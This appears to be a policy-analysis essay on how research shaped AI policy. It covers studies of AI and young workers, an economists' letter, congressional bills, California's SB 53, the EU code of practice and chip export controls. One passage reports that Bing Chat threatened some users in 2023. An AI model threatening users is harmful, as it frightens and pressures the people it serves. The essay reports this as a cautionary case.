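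An experiment in Pakistan came closer to measuring decisions. In *AI Education as State Capacity*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) randomly assigned senior civil servants to workshops about AI, which made them more willing to adopt it and affected how much they spent on digitisation. Some also heard from campaigners for fairness in AI, which reduced both their enthusiasm and the funding. These were real decisions by powerful officials, who moved in whichever direction their instructors encouraged. But the experiment tested training and campaigning, not whether officials respond to a particular research finding. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown officials research on AI and then measured whether their decisions changed.

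The results on letters are therefore a rough guide at best. Several researchers had tested reminder letters, so a presenter could tell Brazilian mayors that the letters raise tax payments by about 12 per cent. Nobody has run a randomised trial of whether licensing AI companies reduces accidents. Officials who ask how AI will affect employment get forecasts, which often disagree. They may be too confident in whichever forecast they see first, and a forecast has no sample size to help them judge how uncertain it is. People also disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it regulates AI at all.

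Opposition is an even bigger difference. A mayor can order reminder letters, and late taxpayers have no organized lobby to fight them. A national law on AI has to pass a legislature, and companies that would lose money from it can campaign against it. The tariff of 1930 and the failed carbon tax are better guides to such cases than the reminder letters are. Party divisions may make agreement harder still. Early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan, but *How New Issues Become Polarized* draws on a survey of 129 state legislators to examine how this could change.

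Inertia might matter less for major AI laws than for letters. The American cities neglected their results largely because nobody in charge made them a priority, whereas presidents and party leaders already pay attention to AI. Inertia probably matters more once a law or order reaches the agencies that must carry it out. An agency that already checks software before buying it could add a test for discrimination fairly easily. Acting on research that called for a new inspection office would be harder, however good the research was.

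Some AI decisions are small enough to resemble the ones in these experiments. A city could give an AI assistant to half of its benefits offices, chosen at random, and see whether people got their money sooner. Larger trials are possible too. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study of 633 policies, including carbon trading and insurance for farmers, that China tried out in some regions before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. The government extended 54 per cent of them to the whole country. But the regions were not typical, and local politicians made a special effort during the trials, so the policies probably looked better than they were.

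## Has economics changed US policy on AI and work?

Economists should find it easier to influence AI policy on jobs than on most other subjects, because they already study hiring and wages. Since 2025 their work has reached senators, central bankers and the White House. But it does not seem to have led to any federal law by early December 2026, and most of the bills before Congress would mainly collect data or pay for training.

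### The study of young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), from Stanford University, is the best-known research. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. The records cover millions of people, enough to follow small groups such as young programmers, few of whom appear in government surveys.

The economists sorted occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI can do. They then compared how the number of employees aged 22 to 25 changed in the most exposed occupations and in the rest after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They also adjusted for changes at each employer, so that staff cuts a firm made across all jobs for other reasons would not be attributed to AI.

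*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* originally reported, in August 2025, that employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. A revision a year later, with data up to June 2026, put the employment gap between exposed and less exposed young workers at 19 per cent. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them.

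The 19 per cent figure measures how far employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell behind that in other jobs, not the share of exposed jobs that disappeared. In a note on the revision, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) says that employment of young workers in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 per cent. If the number of young people in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 89 while the number in other jobs rose from 100 to 110, the first group would be 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace. About half of that gap would come from growth in the other jobs.

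Many economists doubt that AI is the main cause. Liya Palagashvili, a labour economist at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, reviewed the objections for a Senate subcommittee. In *AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili (2026) pointed out that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Young people in jobs with little exposure to AI have also done worse, which suggests a wider economic problem. Payroll records also leave out people who work for themselves, so a graduate who becomes a freelance designer looks the same as one who never found work.

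The sample has problems too. AEI's *Did the Canaries Just Die?* notes that ADP's customers are disproportionately fast-growing firms and firms in the Northeast, and that the study leaves out nearly 30 per cent of workers because their records have no job title. Even exposure to AI is hard to define. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of it and found that they disagreed most about the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers and writers.

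Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms and accounted for higher interest rates and remote work, but it shrank when they accounted for education. Some of the trends also began before generative AI, and the pattern was weaker in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. The study is good evidence that young people entering these jobs fared worse, but weaker evidence about why. Officials need to know the cause because lower interest rates might help if the problem is a weak economy, but would do less for people whose work AI can do.

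### Who in government took notice

Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook made this last point when she told business economists that AI might raise unemployment in a way that rate cuts could not counter, according to The Standard's *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes*. She cited the trouble some people were having finding entry-level jobs as evidence that the change had begun. If the Fed refuses to cut rates for this reason, research on AI and jobs will have had a large effect.

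It would still be hard to credit the Stanford study, because official figures pointed in the same direction. SIEPR, the university's economic policy institute, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Another Fed governor, Michael Barr, drew a calmer conclusion in February. He described three possible futures and said that research seemed most consistent with the mildest, in which AI spreads gradually and most workers adjust (Axios, *Fed governor Barr*, 2026).

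Palagashvili cited the study, along with the case against it, in written testimony to the Senate in July 2026. The study may also have reached the White House. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* includes its author's recollection of White House staff asking who the "canaries" of AI were. The staff may have got the word from the study's title, but miners' canaries are a common metaphor.

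Senators who wrote bills often used other numbers. So many estimates are available that a senator can usually find one to support a bill that is already written. When Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed in November 2025 that large companies report layoffs caused by AI, Hawley said that AI could push unemployment up by as much as 20 per cent in five years, according to ESG Dive. The Stanford economists have found no economy-wide job losses. Sponsors of a Democratic bill cited a study from MIT (Shine My Crown's *Lisa Blunt Rochester Joins Senate Democrats to Push Workforce Protections*).

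The Council of Economic Advisers has access to the president that academics lack, but it has mostly supported what he was already doing. The council's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, concentrates on which countries are ahead, and presents faster innovation, new infrastructure and deregulation as the groundwork for American dominance. A month later, Citrini, a financial research firm, published a scenario in which AI made much human labour obsolete, and the stock market fell. When Bloomberg asked the council's acting chair, Pierre Yared, about it, he played down the danger, according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. In both cases, White House economists were explaining the president's policy to the public, and there is no sign that they changed it.

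### The letter of July 2026

Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the Stanford study, also helped organise the July 2026 appeal by more than 200 economists and other researchers. The Associated Press counted 16 Nobel laureates among them (*Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, ABC News, 2026). Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed.

The four-sentence letter warns that AI may become far more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. This could destroy many jobs or greatly raise living standards. The letter calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "act now" to understand the economics and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would make AI complement people.

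The letter doesn't propose a tax, a benefit, a law or a new agency, and it sets no deadline. By contrast, the economists who called for a carbon tax in 2019 said what the government should tax and how it should use the money. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) explains that the organisers got broad agreement by keeping the statement "tight and vague". Paul Krugman, on the left, and Tyler Cowen, on the right, could both sign because neither had to accept the other's policies.

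AI companies could sign for the same reason. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder all signed, according to *Top Economists, AI Leaders Warn of Rapid Economic Upheaval*. One of the four organisers, the economist Anton Korinek, was on leave from the University of Virginia to lead a group at Anthropic that studies the economics of transformative AI (UVA Darden (2026)). These people know more than most about where the technology is going, but their signatures don't show that their companies would accept a new tax or a limit on what they sell.

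John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, attacked the letter for asking governments to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and said the officials who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed the letter, replied that companies were trying to build machines that would push people out of meaningful work, so steering them should come first.

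They disagree about whether companies left alone will choose kinds of AI that help workers, and whether governments would choose any better. The letter does not help settle either question, and its organisers admit how little they know. Tom Cunningham, one of the four, compared the situation to driving in fog, in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Korinek responds to critics like Cochrane that steam and electricity gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them only a few years, and that anyone who waits for certainty will be too late. This is a good argument for preparing, but it does not help a senator choose between a tax on AI companies and a training grant.

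The letter does badly on the tests for influence because it made no specific request that a government could grant. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI and jobs 16 days after the letter, but the bill it discussed was already more than seven months old. The clearest link to a later proposal is that Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary who signed the letter, in September praised a bill to tax AI companies.

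### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced many bills on AI and work. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief by the research institute GovAI, reviews six from the year to mid-March 2026. They mostly propose collecting better data or supporting training through pilots, grants and tax credits. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably identify which layoffs AI has caused, or that training programmes could grow quickly enough if AI replaced workers suddenly. It thinks Congress should also strengthen unemployment insurance and plan for much larger changes.

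Some later proposals go further. The table gives the main ones, with three of the six that GovAI reviewed.

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make large employers report layoffs caused by AI | Introduced, November 2025 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Collect data and forecast employment | Sent to committee, December 2025; hearing, July 2026 |
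| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Set up a commission on training, unemployment insurance and tax | Sent to committee, March 2026 |
| S. 4742 | Improve federal data on AI and work | Sent to committee, June 2026 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Set national AI rules, including some on layoffs | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Create a fund for workers, paid for by AI companies | Introduced, September 2026 |
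| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Expand unemployment benefits | Introduced, October 2026 |

None of these bills appears to have passed either chamber by early December. In July, LegiScan's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) still listed that bill in committee with no amendments, and FastDemocracy's *S 4742* (2026) lists no action on S. 4742 after the day it was introduced. McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026) reports that the House left Washington in September until after the midterm elections, without acting on AI. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

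The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* is the most detailed of the data bills and has sponsors from both parties. Under the bill, the Labor Department would set up a research hub and could hire up to 20 experts in AI and related fields. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would add questions about AI to five existing surveys. Employers who announced a mass layoff would have to say whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate the percentage of job losses it accounted for.

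The bill would also require the government to publish an unusual kind of forecast, giving a range for employment in each of at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead. The range would normally run from the 20th to the 80th percentile of what forecasters expect, so the true figure should fall inside it about 60 per cent of the time. If only three of 15 occupations landed within their ranges, instead of the expected nine or so, people would know that the forecasters had been too confident. The department would have to score every forecast and compare it with a simple alternative, such as extending the existing trend.

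The October bill, from Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, would expand support for people who lose work. Unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reached 8.5 per cent, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. People who lost their jobs to new technology could get a further 26 weeks of support while they retrained. Gig workers and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover would get a separate allowance. Wyden has also proposed a tax on data centres, partly to pay for this kind of support.

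Blake thought the bill was unlikely to pass because Democrats did not control the Senate. They have since won control, so a new version could do better there next year, but it would still have to pass the House and get the president's signature.

### Where the bills came from

The PREPARE Act's list of findings doesn't mention any study, but economists and forecasters clearly influenced the rest of the text. It asks for prediction intervals and scoring rules, which politicians rarely request on their own initiative. The bill would require the Labor Department to invite economists to a workshop and include experts who disagree about how fast AI will affect jobs. Participants would have to rank the data they want by usefulness and criticise the Bureau of Labor Statistics' assumptions about AI.

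As with acid rain and spectrum, economists probably had less influence on the decision to act, here by writing a bill, than on the method. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Push for Better Data as AI’s Workforce Impact Comes into Focus* (2026) says that voters, economists and policymakers were all worried. Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Banks, Hassan, Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Better Forecast AI’s Impact* (2025) presents the research hub as a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan, so the White House had already shown an interest. Even people who think AI is good for workers want better figures. *AI and the Labor Market*, from the America First Policy Institute, a group close to Trump, argues that AI has probably raised employment if it has affected it at all, but still asks the Labor Department to track AI's effects and large firms to report them.

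At the July hearing, Palagashvili supported the PREPARE Act but asked senators to change it. For example, she wanted the government to link firms' answers about AI to records of whom they hire and what they pay, so that researchers could compare firms that use AI with firms that do not. She also wanted the National Science Foundation to work with the research hub. If a later version of the bill includes these changes, her testimony will be a plausible cause. The other witnesses included the heads of an Indiana research centre and a workforce group. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the panel largely played down the danger of mass unemployment.

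Unions are more prominent among the supporters of the September bill, from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. His *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund for workers that would take money from the companies benefiting most from AI. In his *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers praise the bill for giving workers a say. Erika McEntarfer, an economist who used to run the Bureau of Labor Statistics, praises its policies for displaced workers. Unions would want companies to pay for displaced workers whatever economists said, so the bill does poorly on the fourth test.

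Wyden's stated reason for his bill was that Americans felt "the looming fear of AI job losses". In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, nearly 80 per cent said that protecting workers from AI was extremely or very important. His main proposal also fits poorly with the Stanford findings. Longer unemployment benefits help people who have lost a job, but the study found that young people were struggling to get hired. Many of them have not worked long enough to qualify for ordinary benefits, and the national unemployment rate could stay far below 8.5 per cent while their prospects got worse. The allowance for people outside the system might reach some of them. If the study had shaped the bill, its main proposal would probably have been help for first-time jobseekers.

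Economists have long recommended benefits that grow automatically when unemployment rises, so older research may still have influenced Wyden, as it did the politicians who deregulated airlines.

### Can the government collect the data?

When statistical agencies ask firms about AI, the answers depend heavily on the wording. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services and instead asked whether they used it in any part of the business. Reported use rose from 10 per cent to 17 per cent. Palagashvili notes that estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9 to 78 per cent, depending on the source and definition.

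Existing surveys also miss much of what economists want to know. A household survey records that someone is an accountant, but not that software now does half of their work. A business survey may record that a firm uses AI, but agencies do not routinely link that answer to data on the firm's hiring or wages. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, examined these survey systems in June 2026 and found that they may be badly suited to tracking AI's effects on work, according to Legis1 (2026).

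Layoff notices have a different problem, which is that employers may misreport why they cut staff. An employer with poor sales may attribute the cuts to AI because that sounds more modern, while one that has replaced people with AI may not say so, to avoid bad publicity. The PREPARE Act would accept any estimate made in good faith, so either kind of misreporting would be hard to catch. Notices would also not cover firms that stop recruiting graduates instead of laying people off, which seems to be more common so far.

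The agencies could fix some of this without Congress. The Census Bureau changed its question on its own, and the Labor Department has taken first steps to carry out the White House's AI framework, according to the CHRO Association's *Congress, DOL Move Forward on White House AI Plan*. But new surveys and links between databases cost money. The PREPARE Act would authorise at least $39 million over five years, mostly for forecasts, data sharing, expert staff and a forecasting prize. It rules out new money for the research hub or the survey questions, so agencies would have to pay for them from existing budgets.

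The most up-to-date figures come from outside government. The Stanford economists now update their main results every month using ADP's records, and Anthropic and Microsoft hold data on what people use their AI systems for. Officials who rely on these figures depend on companies that can change the terms of access or withdraw it. The PREPARE Act would encourage but not require companies to share such data with the government.

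### A small gain or a policy device?

Better data may seem a small result for so much research. Adding a survey question doesn't get anyone a job, and politicians asked to act on AI can support a study without upsetting AI companies. Weiss noticed that agencies sometimes use research this way to deflect criticism. The PREPARE Act's measures would also be temporary, because the research hub would lose its legal basis after four years and the duty to make forecasts would end after five.

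More hopefully, data could become a policy device, like the FCC's auction or the Congressional Budget Office's estimates. Wyden's bill would tie benefits to the unemployment rate, so that they could be extended without anyone having to persuade Congress again. A future Congress could do the same for AI, for example by paying for retraining in any occupation where employment fell below a certain level. It would need a measure that both parties trusted and several years of data to know what was normal. Economists who design that measure now could affect decisions long after people stop discussing the Stanford study.

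Data directs policy only when a law attaches money or duties to it, and the PREPARE Act would not go that far. It would give the Labor Department two years to report on how it might use the new forecasts when choosing which training programmes to fund. A later Congress or labor secretary would still have to act on the report. They would also have to not interfere with the statisticians when the figures were embarrassing. In August 2025, Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures.

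## Who supplied the ideas behind AI laws and chip export rules?

Congress has passed no law on AI and jobs, but governments have acted on other parts of AI policy. In 2025 California passed a safety law for frontier AI, and the European Union (EU) issued a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. Researchers outside government contributed to all three policies. Most were computer scientists, lawyers or security analysts, and academic social science played a small part.

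### California asks for advice

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He complained that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and said that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

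Newsom asked three people to lead a working group that would advise him: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a lawyer and political scientist who is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and finished the report in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described the group's approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies would explain how they manage risks and outsiders could check those explanations. The group took no position on any bill.

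Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did little more than protect whistleblowers at AI companies when it began in February 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. On 9 July, three weeks after the working group's final report, he announced much broader amendments. Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor of the bill, said the amendments would turn the group's recommendations into law. Business groups objected, Wiener narrowed the bill in early September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

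### What survived the bargaining

The table compares the working group's main suggestions with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text that became law.

| Working group's suggestion | Outcome in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Companies disclose how they manage risks and protect their models from theft | Survived: large developers must publish a plan and follow it |
| Companies disclose how they test models before release | Mostly survived: large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part |
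| Companies disclose where their training data comes from | Not in the law, though a 2024 state law covers some of this |
| Companies or distributors disclose how people use models across the economy | Not in the law |
| Independent experts assess risks | Weakened: an earlier version required audits from 2030 |
| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models | Not in the law |
| Protection for whistleblowers, possibly including contractors | Survived for employees who deal with the most serious risks, but not for contractors |
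| Developers must report serious incidents, and users may | Survived |
| No reliance on company size, or on computing power alone, to decide who must comply | Mostly rejected: basic duties depend on computing power, and stricter ones on revenue as well |

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the concessions Wiener made to satisfy opponents. Besides the concessions on audits and contractors, he lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited the stricter duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, instead of $100 million.

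SB 53 kept most of the working group's proposals for disclosure by companies but dropped most of those for outside checking. The working group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key instruments for transparency. Legislators copied that sentence into the opening of the law but left out third-party evaluations. Bommasani and colleagues had argued that developers cannot fully understand the risks of their own products, and that thousands of outside testers would notice problems that a company's staff miss. SB 53 does not stop companies from forbidding such testing in their terms of service, as they often do, or from cutting off a researcher's access to a model for exposing a flaw.

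The working group's influence is easiest to see in a technical part of SB 53. The group had suggested asking three questions about any rule for deciding which companies a law covers: whether a company can tell in advance if the law will apply to it, how hard the relevant quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider the same three points each year when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. Hardly anyone but a policy researcher would have thought to ask for this. But the department can only advise, and its first recommendations are not due until January 2027.

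Supporters and opponents of SB 53 also both cited the report to support their positions. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that it put "trust but verify" into practice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the working group's doubts about company size, and complained that the bill missed small companies with dangerous models. These groups were probably not mainly worried that too few companies would have to comply. This looks like what Weiss called symbolic use.

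### Would California have passed the law anyway?

The legislature had already passed a stronger bill in 2024, so the governor was the main obstacle. He had said he wanted a law based on evidence and had chosen the experts himself. After their report, it would have been awkward for him to veto a bill that followed much of their advice. He instead presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. This is the best argument that the report influenced the decision, and the timing of Wiener's amendments supports it.

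But much of SB 53 is older than the report. The 2024 bill already had whistleblower protections, safety plans published in edited form, and a plan for a public computing centre that researchers could use. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, the same month the California group finished its report, so it offers a rough comparison. That bill also required safety plans, whistleblower protections and incident reports. The committee's analysis mentions two features of SB 53 that the New York bill lacked and the working group had recommended: a public report on each model a company releases, and a way to report incidents inside the company. It is a reasonable guess that the report added at least those two features.

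The law also required little of the companies. Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. A governor who wanted to look tough on AI without driving companies away might have signed such a bill even without the report.

Other states offer weak evidence on whether advice like this leads to laws. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. They cite an earlier finding that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But legislators who already want a law may set up a committee as the first step, so the committees may not have caused the laws. California is a somewhat better test because Newsom set up his group after vetoing a bill. The group's report probably affected the content of SB 53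 and made it easier for him to sign. It is less likely that California needed the report to pass a law at all.

The working group drew on research about society, though this was closer to policy history than to the economics or sociology of AI. It thanked early readers from computer science, economics, engineering, information, law and public policy, and its historical examples came from the regulation of tobacco, energy, pesticides and seat belts. Tobacco companies had hidden their knowledge that smoking causes cancer, and the legislative committee used this example to explain why AI companies should publish what they know about risks, so the research helped to justify a legal duty.

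The group left AI's effects on work out of its report because it understood Newsom's request to be about governing frontier models. It did recommend more openness about how people use AI across the economy, which labour economists badly need, but SB 53 does not require this. In a 2024 transparency index, developers averaged 15 per cent for this kind of openness, the lowest score in any area.

### Academics and the EU code

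Some of the same people helped to write Europe's rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most powerful general-purpose models, but gives little detail on how. In September 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice that companies can use to show they comply. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also reviewed the draft of the California report, chaired the group on technical safety measures. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was a vice-chair of another group.

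The other chairs were two more AI researchers, a law professor, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford. None was mainly an economist or a sociologist. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments from companies, campaigners and governments, and finished in July.

The early drafts required companies to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, a subject that sociologists have studied for years. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The final code requires them to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion to decide that discrimination is not one of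 them. In Washington, the checks for discrimination that drew most on Alondra Nelson's Blueprint disappeared at about the same time.

The final list included manipulation, which psychologists and political scientists study, so social science was not entirely absent. The code also kept more outside checking than California did. Companies must generally have independent evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

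The academics had a very direct route to influence because they wrote the text. But the Act had already fixed the companies' duties, and the Commission had to approve the result. Companies could also refuse to sign. Meta did, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The chairs therefore had to write something that most companies would accept. They probably had a lot of influence over how companies assess risk, but almost none over whether Europe would regulate these models.

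### Who wanted to restrict China's chips?

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips, make its own and build supercomputers. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the most expansive export control action in decades. Earlier policy had mostly aimed to keep the United States a certain distance ahead. But in September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in technologies such as AI the country needed "as large a lead as possible" (CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*).

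Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had been studying the chip supply chain since 2019. They pointed out that a few companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made machines that China needed to produce advanced chips. In 2020 two of the analysts, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, argued for restricting those machines so that China would keep depending on chips from democracies. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, recommended similar controls to a congressional committee that September. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 urged the government to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

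Some of these people then moved into government. In 2021 Matheny took a senior White House post on technology and national security, and Khan joined the National Security Council. Kevin Wolf, an export lawyer who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, moved the other way and became a fellow at CSET in 2022. He had thirty years' experience in the field, according to *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022).

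CSET also supplied evidence that the Chinese military was buying American-designed AI chips through intermediaries, which its analysts found in military purchasing records. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) says that such findings strengthened the case for a wider ban. Existing rules prohibited military sales, but officials could not easily tell which Chinese buyers were acting for the military. Banning all sales of the most powerful chips to China would remove the need to identify those buyers.

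Officials could have kept the narrower controls that had been in place for almost two years, as some foreign policy analysts wanted. These analysts argued that a wide ban would push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Economists and political scientists might have helped to settle this, for example by studying how countries had responded to earlier embargoes, but officials went ahead with the ban while experts still disagreed.

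It is hard to know what security officials would have done without CSET, but those already worried about China would probably have tightened the export rules again. Before Khan and Matheny joined the government, the first Trump administration had already cut off much of the chip supply to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and had pressed the Dutch government to stop the most advanced chipmaking machines from reaching China. Officials may also have hired Khan and Matheny because they liked the policies the two had proposed. If so, their appointments are better evidence of what the White House already wanted than of what changed its mind.

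The analysts' ideas more plausibly affected the design of the 2022 rule. It concentrated on the chips used to train AI, identified them by performance, and restricted chipmaking machines for which China had few other suppliers. Writing such a rule required knowing the industry well, and CSET had already published much of the analysis needed. Even so, officials did not follow all the published advice. Matheny had called for controls agreed with allies, but the Commerce Department acted alone. According to JD Supra, Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said that national security required the department to act then, while talks with Japan and the Netherlands continued.

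The Biden administration tightened the chip export rules in 2023 and 2024. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip that the earlier rules had blocked, in return for a quarter of the proceeds, so a commercial offer could override years of security analysis. Chinese companies could also get around the rules by renting American chips in other countries' data centres, a gap researchers had been describing since at least 2023. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Research may have helped officials see the problem, but it was not enough to make them act quickly.

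CSET belongs to a university, but its work on chips was mostly engineering, trade data and law, combined with ideas about strategy. Although Matheny has a doctorate in applied economics, the work was not the kind of research that usually appears in economics or political science journals. It did have two of the advantages behind economists' past successes: a proposal ready to use and sponsors in office.

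### An unexplained restriction in June 2026

The government has also restricted AI models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department limited exports of two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted the limits on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and users began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had launched the models on 9 June, so the restriction lasted three weeks at most.

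There is no sign that outside research influenced the restriction. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that it followed a Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that the company still did not know the reason for the restriction when it ended. Officials may have consulted researchers privately, but without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell what evidence, if any, they used.

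### Does asking for evidence delay regulation?

People disagree about how much evidence governments should have before they act on AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that a high standard of proof can become an excuse for delay. They object to postponing rules that would help produce evidence, not to the use of evidence itself.

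They begin by arguing that a government that waits for proof of harm may wait a long time if only companies can supply that proof. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it.

Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A tester can easily count the insults in a chatbot's answers, but may miss subtler prejudice in how it describes people. A disaster that has not happened yet leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions, which made engineers too confident, before it exploded on the tenth.

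Casper and colleagues also point to companies with an interest in delaying regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research while their products continued to cause harm. Casper and colleagues see a similar danger in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures. Five of its 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Li, who soon afterwards led the California working group. A note later added to the article said that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them.

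A larger group of authors, including Li, Chayes, Cuéllar and Nelson, developed the argument in *Science* in July 2025. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, the *Science* paper's lead author, accepts that people have used the demand for evidence to block regulation. He says governments should make rules that generate evidence, so that a lack of it does not stop them from acting. Such rules could require companies to disclose more, encourage outside testing before release, and protect independent researchers who test models in good faith.

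The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both would start with rules that produce information, and such rules are cheap. Suppose a rule would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 billion. If the rule costs $1 million, it is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above one in a thousand. If it costs $500 million, the chance must be above one in two. So it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before banning the release of a model than before making a company publish its safety plan.

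They still differ over expensive measures against disasters that have never happened, such as losing control of an AI system. Nobody can estimate well how likely these disasters are. People who insist on good data will usually reject such measures, while those who fear irreversible harm may accept them on weaker evidence. More research may narrow this disagreement, but people also differ on whether they would rather risk paying for an unnecessary measure or failing to prevent a disaster.

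California's experience partly supports both sides. Newsom's demand for evidence delayed a law by a year, and the law he signed was much weaker than the bill he had vetoed, which is roughly what Casper and colleagues feared. But the delay ended, and the new law does generate evidence. Its main weakness is that, after the September cuts, most of that evidence will come from the companies themselves.

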